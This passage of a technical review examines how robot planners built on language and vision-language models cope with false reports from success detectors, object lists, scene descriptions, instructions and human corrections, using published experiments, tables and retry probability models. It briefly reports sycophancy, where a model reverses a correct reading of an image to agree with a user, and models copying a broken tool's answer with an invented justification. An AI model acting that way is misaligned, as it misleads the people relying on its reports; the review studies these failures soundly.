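Reasoning tasks used indirect instructions, such as to put the sourest fruit in the bowl. The detector made no clear difference on short tasks, which need only one command. On long tasks it gained 5 points over the timer, a little more than twice the standard error of the difference.

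That gain is less certain than it looks in the table, because the paper reports two different scores on long tasks for what appears to be the same timer set-up. A comparison of memory lengths gives 58.2%, with identical scores on the other two kinds of task, while five other comparisons give 52.4%. If 58.2% is correct, the detector brought no benefit on long tasks. The gain of 8 points on reasoning tasks would remain, although the paper lists the same 80.9% for its best complete system, which had other improvements as well.

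In the corruption test, Hu and colleagues raised the false-success rate and the false-failure rate separately, using corruption probabilities of 10%, 30% and 50%. At 10%, neither kind of error did any harm, and success rose slightly. At higher rates, false successes reduced performance drastically, while false failures had a moderate effect. The researchers explain that a false report of completion makes the planner move on to a new command.

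The system's design may explain why a 10% rate of false successes did no harm. A false success returns control early to the planner, which chooses the next command from the current scene instead of following a fixed plan. In a separate test of the timer, shorter intervals generally improved performance. The study's standard set-up also gave the planner a scene description that included contacts from the simulator. If the corruption test used this set-up, the planner had accurate evidence against many of the false reports. Without that evidence, false successes might do harm at lower rates.

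Hu and colleagues caution that false failures may last longer with a real detector than in their experiments. Their artificial errors were independent from one check to the next, so a detector that missed a finished step would probably recognise it soon afterwards. A real detector tends to repeat its mistake while the scene looks the same, so the command may run for a very long time. This has the same effect as setting a timer too long, which caused multi-step tasks to run out of time.

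When a detector's errors are independent, repeated checks make a false success more likely and a persistent false failure less likely. Suppose a detector checks a ten-second command twice a second, and each check on the unfinished step has a 5% chance of a false success. Over 20 independent checks, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the errors depended only on the scene, and the scene looked much the same throughout, the checks would tend to agree and the chance would stay near 5%. A detector that misses a finished step 40% of the time would miss it in all of three independent checks only 6% of the time, but 40% of the time if every check gave the same result.

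Independent errors therefore make false successes look more harmful, and false failures less harmful, than they would be with a real detector. Both effects favour Hu and colleagues' conclusion, so their ranking needs to be confirmed with a real detector's errors rather than errors added by hand.

One precaution is to have the planner move on only after two success reports in a row. By the same arithmetic, this lowers the 64% chance to below 5%, with only a short delay after each real success. It works only to the extent that the errors are independent.

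### LADDER's record of real errors

*LADDER* (2026), a set of 145 pick-and-place tasks, provides evidence from a real detector in simulation. Each task has one to ten subgoals, and each subgoal is to move one object to one place. The researchers ran 2,024 episodes with each system to compare several ways of deciding when to start the next subgoal. All the systems in the table below use a VLA to move the arm.

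The simplest system moves to the next subgoal after a fixed time. Another uses proprioception and moves on when the gripper opens after being closed for a while, which usually means that the robot has released something. A third waits for the same signal, then queries a VLM, Gemini 3.7 Flash, to check whether the object is in place, and repeats the subgoal if it is not. VoLo queries a VLM at regular intervals while the arm is moving. The perfect verifier reads the answer from the simulator and also receives the correct list of subgoals.

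| How the system decides to go on | Tasks completed | Subgoals lost by moving on too early |
|---|---|---|
| VLA alone, with the full instruction | 11.0% | not applicable |
| Fixed time | 18.4% | 43% |
| Gripper signal | 21.7% | 33% |
| Gripper signal, then VLM check | 25.0% | 3% |
| VLM check at regular intervals (VoLo) | 25.3% | 12% |
| Perfect verifier | 29.6% | 0% |

For the last column, the researchers reconstructed every episode from logs of the objects' positions, the gripper, the system's decisions and the simulator's own test of success. They assigned each unfinished subgoal a physical cause, such as a missed grasp or an object dropped on the way, then checked whether a decision by the planning system had made the loss final. In one such case, the system wrongly judged a subgoal done, went on and never came back. In another, time ran out while the system was still commanding a subgoal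 that was already finished, so it never started the later ones.

Going on without any check has the same effect as using a detector that always reports success. Adding the VLM check to the gripper signal reduced the subgoals lost in this way from 33% to 3%, but it raised the share of completed tasks by only 3.4 points. On RoboLab-Long, one of LADDER's three test sets, the share fell from 28.1% to 25.6%, though that could be chance. The robot now kept retrying failed steps that the VLA often could not complete, so it never reached another 22% of subgoals. With the perfect verifier the figure was 24%, so these losses come mainly from correct reports of failure on steps that the VLA could not do.

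#### The cost of one error

The VLM checker made 23,145 calls during these runs. Judged against the simulator, 11.4% of its success reports were false (88.6% precision), and it missed 38.2% of finished subgoals (61.8% recall). For every 100 finished subgoals it checked, it gave about 38 false failures and 8 false successes, so false failures were almost five times as common.

The table compares the same calculation for each test set with the subgoals lost to each error. The last column includes the rare cases in which the robot picked up a finished object again because the system was still commanding that step.

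| Test set | False failures for each false success | Subgoals lost to false successes | Subgoals lost to false failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimplerEnv-Long | 5.4 | 2.2% | 1.7% |
| RobotArena-∞-Long | 5.9 | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| RoboLab-Long | 3.1 | 5.4% | 1.1% |

False successes and false failures did similar amounts of damage in total, and on RobotArena-∞-Long false failures did more. But a single false success did about 7 times as much damage as a single false failure on the first test set, 3.5 times as much on the second and 15 times as much on the third. These errors came from a real VLM, which may have tended to repeat its mistakes, so LADDER supports Hu and colleagues' ranking without relying on their assumption that errors are independent.

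The ratios are rough and probably understate the harm from false failures. If a false failure wastes time early in an episode and the robot later runs out of time on a step that really is unfinished, the reconstruction does not attribute the loss to the false failure. But the total effect cannot be very large. The perfect verifier, which made neither error, completed only 4.5 percentage points more tasks than the VLM check, and part of that difference comes from its correct list of subgoals and faster switching.

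Damage to finished work was also rare. On RoboLab-Long, the robot picked up objects that were already in place and failed to put them back in 5.1% of subgoals. The rate was the same with the perfect verifier, so false failures were not the main cause. Only 0.1% of subgoals were lost because the system was still commanding a step that was already finished when the arm removed the object.

#### Spare time in the tests

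LADDER's time limits were generous, which helps explain why false failures did so little harm. Successful runs with a VLA took 36% to 45% of the allowed time on average. Half of the failed runs completed no further subgoals after the first 28% of that time. Most robots therefore had time to spare or had stopped making progress long before the limit.

The clock also stopped while a system waited for a VLM's answer, though on a real robot it would keep running. In Liu and colleagues' simulated household tasks, waiting for the VLMs took just over half the total running time, so each needless check or new plan would add a noticeable delay.

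VoLo's results show that an error's benefit can offset its harm when time is limited. VoLo lost 12% of subgoals to false successes, against 3% for the system that checked after the gripper opened, yet the two completed almost the same share of tasks (25.3% and 25.0%). Moving on too early kept VoLo from spending the whole episode on one difficult object. VoLo also made about twice as many VLM calls per episode, and its more frequent checks on unfinished steps may be one reason for its extra false successes. The systems also differ in their prompts and replanning, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of more frequent checks.

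### A retry model that allows for damage

In the earlier retry formula, a needless retry counts as a fresh attempt. To vary how often a needless retry undoes a finished step, let q be the chance that the step stays finished. The retry does no harm if q is 1 and always undoes the work if q is 0, although the robot can still do the step again.

Let V be the probability that the step is truly done when the planner moves on, and let S be the same probability when the latest attempt has left the step finished but the detector has not yet reported. The detector then reports success with probability 1 − b. Otherwise the robot retries. With probability q the step is still finished and the situation repeats. With probability 1 − q the step is undone, and the robot gets another chance only if the detector catches the failure. This gives

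S = (1 − b) + b[qS + (1 − q)(1 − a)V].

The first attempt works with probability p. If it fails, the robot again needs the detector to catch the failure, so

V = pS + (1 − p)(1 − a)V.

Solving the two equations gives V for any detector. The table uses p = 0.8 and compares the detector from the can-and-drawer example with one whose two error rates are swapped.

| Chance that a needless retry does no damage (q) | Misses more failures (a = 0.3, b = 0.1) | Raises more false alarms (a = 0.1, b = 0.3) |
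|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.930 | 0.976 |
| 0.8 | 0.923 | 0.966 |
| 0.5 | 0.913 | 0.951 |
| 0 | 0.896 | 0.927 |

The second detector is better in every row. When half of all needless retries undo the step, the step ends up actually done 95.1% of the time with the second detector, compared with 91.3% with the first. The second is still better when every needless retry undoes the step, because the robot can repair that damage with another attempt. After a false success, the planner moves on and, in this model, cannot return to the step.

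The price is time. With q = 0.5, the first detector needs an average of 1.3 attempts per step and the second needs 1.9.

A similar choice arises between real models. *LADDER* also tested VLMs on recorded scenes, where Gemini 3.7 Flash missed 41% of finished subgoals but wrongly passed only 3% of unfinished ones. GPT-6 Astra missed 29% and wrongly passed 14%. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, the retry model gives a per-step success probability of 0.978 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 0.936 for GPT-6 Astra, at 2.3 and 1.8 attempts per step. A robot with plenty of time would therefore do better with Gemini, even though it misses more successes. These figures assume independent errors, and if Gemini kept missing the same finished step, its advantage could disappear.

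### When false failures do more harm

A tight limit on attempts can reverse which error does more harm. Suppose a task has six steps, and the robot must complete each one and have the detector confirm it before the attempts run out. If q = 0.8 and a needless retry has the same chances as any other attempt, the probability of finishing correctly is as follows.

| Attempts allowed for the whole task | Misses more failures (a = 0.3, b = 0.1) | Raises more false alarms (a = 0.1, b = 0.3) |
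|---|---|---|
| 8 | 46% | 22% |
| 10 | 59% | 47% |
| 12 | 61% | 65% |
| No limit | 62% | 81% |

The detector that raises fewer false alarms is better with 11 attempts or fewer, even though it lets through more failures, and the other detector is better with 12 or more. In this example, the turning point is about twice the number of steps. It comes later if false failures persist, because a robot can then use all its remaining attempts on one finished step.

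Fragile objects can also reverse the ranking of the two detectors, even with unlimited attempts. The q model assumes that the robot can repair any damage. Suppose instead that a needless retry either leaves the step finished or ruins it for good, by breaking a glass or spilling its contents. If half of all needless retries ruined the step, the first detector would leave it done 88% of the time and the second 80%. The two detectors do equally well when about one needless retry in six ruins the step. Pouring carries this risk, because a robot that repeats a successful pour may overfill the cup.

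For a very reliable skill, such as the earlier example with p = 0.98, the two detectors perform almost equally well. If q = 0.5, the step ends up done about 97.7% of the time with either one, slightly less than the 98% when the robot moves on without checking.

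## Whether planners notice false reports about the scene

A false report about the scene may come from an object detector, from a VLM that describes the camera image, or from the person giving the instructions. A text-only planner cannot compare the report with the scene, so it can notice an error only if the report conflicts with something else in its prompt, such as the instruction or an earlier report, or with its general knowledge of kitchens. A VLM planner also has the image, so it has a better chance of noticing the error.

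A planner that notices a conflict must also respond to it, by looking again, asking someone or declining the task. In some experiments, models described the conflict in their written reasoning and then planned as if it did not exist.

### Wrong object lists

In Inner Monologue's kitchen experiments, a person typed in the object lists. Huang and colleagues measured the errors of ViLD and MDETR, two object detectors that could replace that person. A detector's precision is the share of the objects it reports that are really there, and its recall is the share of the objects present that it reports.

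| Model | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViLD | 85.7% | 72.0% | 88.9% |
| MDETR | 39.6% | 87.5% | 68.2% |

The smallest counts that fit these percentages are 21 objects listed by ViLD, 18 of them real, and 53 listed by MDETR, 21 of them real. ViLD would have missed 7 real objects and MDETR 3. The rates are therefore rough, but the contrast is too large to be due to chance. About three in five objects on MDETR's lists would have been hallucinated. Huang and colleagues never ran the kitchen planner on either model's lists, so the effect on its tasks is unknown.

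Their block-stacking task, in which the tower's bottom block was hidden at first, shows how a missing object can lead to a wrong plan. A planner that relies on a list of the two visible blocks puts one on the other. If it puts the loose block on the tower, it completes the task by luck. If it moves the top block onto the loose one, it leaves out the hidden block. The researchers therefore put the planner's chance of success at 50% when the list was not updated. Unless the instruction mentions three blocks, nothing in the planner's input indicates that one is missing.

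Since these planners sometimes ignored correct lists too, a planner that departs from its scene report has not necessarily found an error in it.

### Asking a model to check a detector

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) studies "silent" errors, in which a tool returns a wrong result without an error message. In its example, an object detector labels a tomato as an apple and passes the label to the program that plans the robot's actions. The error matters if the task involves the tomato or an apple, but a mistake about the bread nearby would be harmless.

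In the first experiment, five language models received a broken calculator and 300 arithmetic problems. The calculator's answers had a wrong digit, the wrong sign or the wrong number of digits. GPT-3.5 solved 85% of the problems with its best prompt and no calculator, but only 23% with the broken one. GPT-4 fell from 90% to 76%. The models tended to copy the wrong answer and make up a justification for it. Warning them that the tool could be wrong helped a great deal. When the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, the warning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81%.

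A model can work out a sum for itself, but may find it harder to judge a cluttered kitchen. The second test used 214 outputs from an object detector in ALFRED, a simulated household. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the camera image, the task, the remaining steps and the detector's list. They had to accept or reject the list, rejecting it only if a mistake affected objects that mattered to the task.

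Sun and colleagues tested four prompts. The first had no warning, and the second warned that the detector could be wrong. The third added the detector's confidence scores to the warning. The fourth had a checklist of typical errors, such as missing a small object or confusing an apple with a tomato. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, and a perfect judge would score 100.

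| Prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Pro with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 68 | 68 | 60 | 67 |
| Warning | 68 | 69 | 60 | 66 |
| Confidence scores | 66 | 66 | 56 | 65 |
| Checklist | 67 | 68 | 62 | 66 |

The warning that worked well for arithmetic changed the results by at most one point here. Asking the models to reason first raised Gemini's score by 7 points with the plain prompt but had no effect on GPT-4o's. Giving the models confidence scores lowered the results slightly. Sun and colleagues suggest that raw scores need extra interpretation, since the models had to work out which objects fell below the detector's cut-off.

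These scores are less impressive than they look, because a model could score 67 by rejecting every list if half of them were bad. Both models rejected many acceptable lists. They were very inaccurate on lists without mistakes and more accurate on lists with many. Some of their apparent success may therefore come from a tendency to reject lists, which would make a planner waste time rechecking good ones.

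The test was also easier than a planner's normal job, because the prompt included an explicit request for a judgement. A planner usually receives the list as fact and has to detect any error without such a request. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

### Descriptions that compete with the image

A VLM planner can process images of the scene directly, but it may still rely on a written description. Hu and colleagues tested this with the same simulated tasks and number of trials as in their comparison of rules for returning control to the planner. The planner, Gemini 2.5 Flash, received the camera image in all four versions of the test. In three of them, it also received a description written by the same type of VLM.

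| What the planner received | Short tasks | Long tasks | Reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 67.6% | 38.8% | 69.2% |
| Image and plain description | 67.9% | 35.7% | 62.8% |
| Image and description based on bounding boxes | 73.9% | 47.9% | 68.5% |
| Image and description based on contact information | 75.8% | 52.4% | 72.6% |

The plain description lowered success on long tasks by 3.1 points, which is about 1.5 standard errors and could be chance. It lowered success on reasoning tasks by 6.4 points, which is about 3.6 standard errors and much less likely to be chance. The description came from the same image, so it added no new observations.

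One explanation is that the planner accepted errors in the text that it could have caught using the image. This remains a guess, because Hu and colleagues did not measure how accurate the descriptions were. The descriptions may also have left out things the planner needed. Hu and colleagues prompted the VLM for a concise account of the objects relevant to the task. If the task is to put the sourest fruit in the bowl, the VLM has to identify that fruit before describing the scene. If it picks the wrong fruit, the planner could receive that mistake as a plain statement about the scene.

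In the third version, the VLM first drew a box around each object and then used the boxes to write the description. This raised success on long tasks to 47.9%, although the boxes also came only from the image. Success on reasoning tasks recovered only to about the level reached with the image alone. Contact information from the simulator produced the best results on all three kinds of task, but a real robot would need touch sensors or something similar to provide it.

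Hu and colleagues suggest that text helps because VLMs tend to ignore images as tasks get harder. Similarly, in ViPlan, one VLM solved as many household tasks with a blank image as with a real one. If this explanation is right, planners rely more on the text than on the image, which is why good descriptions help and false ones do harm. Giving the planner a camera image would then protect less against false text than a designer might expect.

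### Instructions that name absent objects

An instruction can also contain a false report. For example, "Put the knives in the dishwasher" implies that there is a dishwasher, even when there isn't one. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models respond when an instruction conflicts with a scene report.

The models received an instruction and a text list of the objects in the scene, with each object's current and possible states. They had to write the goals in a formal notation, for example that the soap should be inside the washing machine and the washing machine should be on. A separate program would normally turn the goals into actions, but the study did not include this step, so it does not show what a robot would have done.

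Chakraborty and colleagues altered prompts from an existing benchmark in four ways:

- They added objects to the instruction that were not in the scene. An instruction to load a washing machine might now mention that it stands near the dishwasher.
- They removed objects that the task needed from the scene list and left the instruction alone.
- They gave the objects in the list different names, such as "pail" for "bucket".
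- They replaced the whole list with objects from an unrelated scene, so that everything the task needed was missing.

This produced 2,574 prompts from two household simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. The researchers tested 12 models, ranging from small open ones to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows how often the models' goals in VirtualHome included the absent objects, except in the column for renamed objects, which shows how often a model went back to the old name.

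| Model | Objects added to the instruction | Needed objects removed | Objects renamed | Everything needed missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 81% | 47% | 28% | 67% |
| Qwen 14B | 73% | 48% | 17% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21% | 47% | 22% | 60% |
| Mistral Large | 9% | 55% | 17% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 31% | 27% | 61% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | under 1% | 46% | 37% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | under 1% | 51% | 8% | 62% |
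| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 8% | 7% | 20% |

The larger models almost always left out the added objects. This does not prove that they detected the objects' absence, because the task did not need those objects and a sensible plan would omit them anyway. Some of the errors in this column were also harmless. In one, the instruction included a warning not to bump into a nonexistent printer, and the model wrote a goal of not touching it.

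Renaming is a different kind of problem, because a model that writes "bucket" when the list has "pail" is still referring to the right object. However, a program that looks up objects by exact name may not find it.

The last column is the most worrying because most of these models still put missing objects into their goals 60% or more of the time when the scene had nothing to do with the task. The share of objects GPT-4o mentioned that were absent from the scene rose from 1% with unaltered prompts to 37% with complete contradictions.

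#### Why contradictions caused the most errors

Chakraborty and colleagues attribute these results mainly to the models' failure to reject impossible tasks. The models tried to complete the instruction by adding absent objects that usually go with it. For example, when both the soap and the washing machine were missing, models tended to add the washing machine but not the soap.

The written reasoning of two small models shows how this can happen. One was given a laundry task and a scene containing a table, a cupboard and a plate. It wrote that the missing washing machine "is a problem", but then suggested that the machine might be "implied but not listed" and followed the instruction anyway.

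More reasoning did not reliably help. Under complete contradiction, Gemini 2.5 Flash used missing objects in 62% of possible cases with its reasoning mode on and 47% with it off. When only some needed objects were missing, the figures were 51% and 39%. But reasoning reduced its use of irrelevant added objects from 5% to almost none.

The test's design explains part of the high rate. If only the soap is missing, a model can leave it out and still write reasonable goals for the clothes and the machine. If everything is missing, it can avoid an error only by writing no goals or using unrelated objects. The rates therefore reflect how readily a model abandons the task as well as whether it detects the mismatch.

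The simulator made a large difference too. In BEHAVIOR, no model used more than 29% of the absent objects under any of the four changes, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used none under complete contradiction. BEHAVIOR's instructions are close to the required goals, such as putting a modem under a table. VirtualHome's instructions can be as general as writing an email, so the model has to infer that it needs a computer and a keyboard, which gives it more opportunities to infer objects that aren't there.

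#### Plans without absent objects

A plan that uses only real objects can still be wrong. For five of the stronger models, Chakraborty and colleagues took the answers that contained no absent objects and counted how many declined the task or gave an empty plan. When some needed objects were missing, between 3% and 20% of these answers did so. When everything was missing, the share ranged from 17% for Mistral Large to 74% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

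Many of the other answers substituted something unsuitable. A model asked to turn on a washing machine that was not there turned on the shower instead. Another instruction was to pick up a cat and stroke it. The model correctly wrote that the goal could not be fulfilled because there was no cat, then set a new goal of picking up some clothes. A check that only tests whether a plan uses absent objects would pass both plans.

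#### Telling the model about its mistake

The researchers also tried to correct three smaller models after their first answer. In general feedback, they told the model that its answer was inconsistent with the scene and asked for a revision. In specific feedback, they named the objects missing from the scene. The table shows how often the models still used missing objects in VirtualHome when the scene contained nothing the task needed.

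| Model | No feedback | General feedback | Missing objects named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 66% | 59% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67% | 61% | 35% |
| Qwen 14B | 71% | 55% | 42% |

The models kept using many of the objects even after feedback named them. The same feedback cut error rates for objects added to the instruction to between 0% and 5%. A model can drop an irrelevant dishwasher and keep the rest of its plan, but dropping everything in a contradictory task leaves it with no plan.

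A short program can name the objects by comparing the plan with the scene list. But the program would treat the list as correct, so it would also delete from the plan a real can that the detector had missed.

Chakraborty and colleagues ran one small test with three VLMs, giving them an image of the scene, a text list or both. When objects were added to the instruction, the rate at which the VLMs used absent objects was 5 to 9 percentage points lower with both than with text alone. For Gemma 3 12B, the rate fell from 33% to 24%. The text and image were both correct in this test, so it does not show what a VLM does when they disagree.

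#### When the list is the thing that is wrong

The scoring in this study treats the scene list as the truth and the instruction as the mistake. In a real kitchen, the mistake could be in either. Suppose users are right nine times in ten when they name a can on the counter. ViLD missed 28% of the objects that were there and, going by the smallest counts that fit its scores, reported about 5% of those that were not. If ViLD does not list the can, the probability that it is there anyway is

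(0.9 × 0.28) / (0.9 × 0.28 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.73.

A planner that assumed the can was present would be right more often than one that refused the task. The best response would usually be to look again from another angle.

Now suppose the user names three objects and the detector lists none of them. Suppose also that either all three are there or none are, perhaps because the user has the wrong room in mind. If the detector's errors are independent, the chance that it misses all three real objects is 0.28³, or about 2%, and the probability that they are there falls from 90% to about 19%. A complete contradiction should therefore be the easiest mismatch to recognise and the best reason to question the instruction, yet most of these models used absent objects most freely in this case.

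### Sending the robot to pick up an absent object

If the planner does not notice the error, the command for the missing object goes to the skill or VLA that moves the arm. A VLA has a camera image, so it could in principle stop. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) tested this by placing a single object on the table and giving an instruction that named a different one. Over 20 attempts for each pair of objects, the VLAs often picked up the object on the table more than 75% of the time.

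A VLA may also reach for an object that isn't there. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from a simulated scene, and the arm still made a grasping movement where the bottle usually stood. It made nearly the same movements when the bottle was present but the instruction was a string of meaningless letters. The researchers conclude that the VLA had memorised the movement and did not check whether the object was there.

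*Bridging Embodiment Gaps* (2025) reports a more encouraging result with a soft robot arm that feeds people. When researchers put an orange on the plate instead of the marshmallows named in the task, two VLAs stopped partway and left the orange alone. The test covered only one substitution, between two very different foods, so it shows that a VLA can stop in such a case but gives little idea of how often one will.

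The two types of error affect the planner's next report differently. If the gripper closes on nothing, proprioception can reveal the mistake. If the planner tells the VLA to pick up a hallucinated can and the VLA picks up a mug, the gripper's sensors will register a successful grasp. Only a detector that checks which object the robot is holding can find that error.

### False reports from people

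A person can mislead a planner by naming the wrong place, giving a bad correction or wrongly confirming that a step worked. Controlled evidence on wrong confirmations is hard to find. Systems that ask a person when uncertain, such as KnowLoop, generally treat the answer as correct. Most relevant experiments concern false instructions or corrections, and several do not involve robots.

The demonstrations by Huang and colleagues show how easily a person's remark can change a plan. A robot told to put two blocks in a bowl failed to lift a purple block, which the researchers had deliberately made too heavy. When a person told the planner that the block was too heavy, it proposed finding a lighter one. The remark was true and consistent with the failed attempt. If the grasp had failed for some other reason, the remark would have been false, but the planner would have had no obvious way to tell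 and might have abandoned a block that the robot could have lifted.

The closest study of such mistakes is *Knowing When to Yield* (2026), which examines when an agent in a text-based simulation should accept a user's correction. It has no human participants. It starts from the premise that a robot that accepts every correction may only replace one planning error with another, while one that resists correction too strongly will reject good advice. Unlike a chatbot, a robot can also check a correction by going to look.

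Looking is especially informative in this simulation because the agent receives a complete list of what is at a location. If the user claims that a mug is in a cupboard and the list has no mug, the claim is false. A real detector with ViLD's recall would give much weaker evidence. Looking also takes time, which the study compares with the burden of asking the user another question. It is still unclear whether the method is better than a well-calibrated policy of asking for clarification.

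A VLM planner may also abandon a correct reading of an image because a person disagrees with it. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with a user's false claim. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) studies it in models that reason about images and lists several signs of it in their written reasoning. A model may describe the image to fit the user's mistake, reach the right answer and then reverse it without citing new visual evidence, or acknowledge the right answer and then construct another interpretation to suit the user. The study concerns conversations about images, but a planner that behaved this way could look into an empty drawer and still report that the can was inside because a person had said so.

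#### Wrong corrections

Some corrections tell the robot how to move, for example to lower the gripper towards the plate. Reversing such a correction can test whether the robot follows its meaning. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) uses a language model to write reversed corrections that keep the same object and destination.

*RoboThink* (2026) compared how two policies, the models that produce the robot's movements, changed their next planned movement after receiving feedback about a drift in the arm's motion. One policy, Fast-WAM, changed its movement in the same way even when the feedback was reversed to mean the opposite. RoboThink's own policy moved in the direction the feedback called for, and in the other direction when the feedback was reversed.

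A policy like Fast-WAM reacts to the presence of a correction, so a wrong one can do harm and even a right one may not help. A policy that follows corrections properly will follow wrong ones as closely as right ones, so it is more important for the planner to check each correction first.

*RoboThink* also covers instructions that swap two objects. An agent rewrites the instruction, and the robot reverses its movements before starting again. In one simulated benchmark, success rose from 52% to 88%. Reversing matters because a policy that has started on the wrong object may not switch to the right one, even with a correct instruction. It was too late to reverse the movements only after the agent had reported that the robot was off task.

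*Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) gives a rough measure of how much a planner can gain from unreliable corrections, although it uses mazes instead of robots. The planner, Claude Haiku 4.5, learned from corrections on 60 practice problems and then attempted 100 new mazes. It solved 55 when the corrections came from a program that was always right, and 35 when the researchers had randomly corrupted half of them. The planner learned something from the mixture, but without a score for no corrections, these figures do not show whether the mixture helped overall. Random errors are also easier to overcome than a person's mistakes, because someone who is wrong about which cupboard holds the cans will probably give the same wrong answer every time the robot asks.

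## Whether a second source catches the first one's errors

Planners often fail to notice that a report is false, so a designer may add a second source and compare the two before the planner acts on either. The comparison helps only if the second source tends to be right when the first is wrong. Sources that share a camera, training data or a whole model may make the same mistakes.

### Requiring two detectors to agree

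The simplest cross-check accepts a success only when two detectors both report it. Suppose each has a false-success rate (a) of 20% and a false-failure rate (b) of 10%. If their errors are independent, both report success on a failed step with probability a², so the false-success rate falls from 20% to 4%. But both report success on a successful step with probability (1 − b)², or 81%, so the false-failure rate rises from 10% to 19%.

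Real detectors seldom make independent errors. The correlation r measures how far their errors coincide, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for detectors that always err on the same steps. The rates for the pair are then

false successes: a² + r·a(1 − a)

false failures: b + (1 − r)·b(1 − b).

The table uses the same r for both kinds of error. The last three rows assume that the skill succeeds with probability 0.8 and that the robot retries until both detectors report success, with the same probabilities on every attempt.

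| | One detector | Two detectors, r = 0 | Two detectors, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-success rate | 20% | 4% | 12% |
| False-failure rate | 10% | 19% | 14.5% |
| Step done when the robot moves on | 94.7% | 98.8% | 96.6% |
| Average attempts per step | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Six-step task completed | 72% | 93% | 81% |

When the correlation between the two detectors' errors is r = 0.5, the second detector removes half as many false successes as it would if the errors were independent, and adds half as many false failures. At r = 1, it changes neither number.

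Much of the benefit comes from reducing one kind of error while increasing the other. The two error rates add up to 0.30 for one detector, 0.23 for an independent pair and 0.265 for the correlated pair. Raising a single detector's threshold has a similar effect on the two kinds of error, so a fair test of a cross-check would compare the pair with a stricter single detector as well as the original.

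### Two models with the same images

The kitchen robot in Inner Monologue used this rule in 2022. Huang and colleagues used a "foresight" detector, which judged the named skill, and a "hindsight" detector, which guessed which skill the robot had performed.

Together, the foresight and hindsight models should be good at catching a successful action on the wrong object. If the planner calls for a coke and the robot picks up a water bottle, the foresight model might accept the grasp, but the hindsight model could label the action "pick up the water". A missed grasp is harder to catch because the hindsight model gives a probability for each of the robot's skills, so it has to rank one highest even when the robot has achieved nothing. If the arm is next to a can, that may well be the skill that the planner called.

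The two models received the same images, and both are based on CLIP, a model that relates images to text. A drawer front that blocks the can hides it from both models, so they probably make some of the same errors.

Huang and colleagues compared the complete detector with no detector, but never with the foresight model alone, so they did not isolate the benefit of the pair. The jump to 90% in their table experiments, when the planner received both object lists and success verdicts, is not evidence for cross-checking either. MDETR supplied both kinds of feedback, and they contained different information.

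### Joint data and camera images

Bedi compared two kinds of sensing on simulated episodes that the robot had flagged as successes. In the first task, a two-armed robot passed a cube from one gripper to the other. In the second, it inserted a peg into a socket. Bedi moved and turned the objects slightly, varied their friction, and let a scripted controller run to the end, so the failures came from the simulated physics rather than altered labels.

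The joint-data detector used 39 statistics about the speeds of the arms' twelve joints. The vision detector used only three numbers from the final image: the object's horizontal and vertical position, and its area in pixels. Bedi trained both and tested them on 150 other episodes per task.

| Task | Detector | False successes caught | True successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube transfer | Joint data | 97% | 3% |
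| Cube transfer | Vision | 99% | 1% |
| Peg insertion | Joint data | 65% | 19% |
| Peg insertion | Vision | 94% | 1% |

Failed cube transfers changed the load on the arm, and so the joints' movements. Bedi therefore regards them as ordinary failures that a loose success flag had mislabelled. A peg beside its socket affects the joint data much less, and the peg task was the only one in which the camera added much.

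Bedi did not test the two detectors together, but the results imply that adding a weak source to a good one can introduce more errors than it removes. The peg percentages fit a test set of 48 false and 102 true successes. Vision missed 3 of the false successes and rejected 1 true one, while joint data missed 17 and rejected 19. A rule that required both to report success could catch at most 3 more false successes than vision alone, and it would reject 19 or 20 true successes instead of 1.

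The study is limited by its use of one random seed, a scripted controller and no sensor noise. The speed differences that revealed failures were only about one part in a thousand, so sensor noise on a real robot would probably hide them. The controller also steered towards the peg's true position, so the arm's path contained a clue about the outcome that another controller might not provide. Bedi treats the joint-data results as upper bounds and concludes that the case for vision is stronger on a real robot.

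The vision detector's task was also easy, because it could pick out the object by colour in a clean rendered image. That would be much harder in a cluttered kitchen with a gripper in the way. The study is good evidence that a camera can reveal failures that joint data miss, but a detector working from real images may not catch 94% of them.

For some questions, body sensing should be the better source. In PLanAR's sorting trials, the gripper's width would usually have contradicted GPT-5.2's false reports that the gripper was empty. It could also have exposed the false report in FailBench that the gripper was holding the grapes.

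### Timing the question and asking about the end state

A gripper signal can also determine when the system queries a VLM. *Make Your VLA More Robust Without More Data By Interleaving Motion Planning* (Choe, Vinodh Sangeetha and colleagues, 2026) describes MPVI, a system for household tasks across several places. A motion planner, which is a conventional program that finds a clear path, moves the robot between places. A VLA handles the objects, and a VLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checks whether each stage of handling is complete.

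MPVI queries the VLM only when the gripper and arm readings suggest that a pick or placement has just ended. After a pick, for example, the gripper has closed but not completely, so it is probably holding something. The motion planner takes over only after both the readings and the VLM indicate success. This agreement rule uses two sources that are less likely to share errors than two models that receive the same image.

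The question describes the end state, such as "there is one soda can in the trash can", instead of the action, such as "the robot placed the can". Choe and colleagues argue that one image is enough to judge the end state, while judging the action requires following events over time. They also skip intermediate checks. If the robot has to pick up a can and throw it away, the VLM checks only whether the can is in the bin, and does so before the robot drives off. They prompt the VLM to confirm success only if it is confident.

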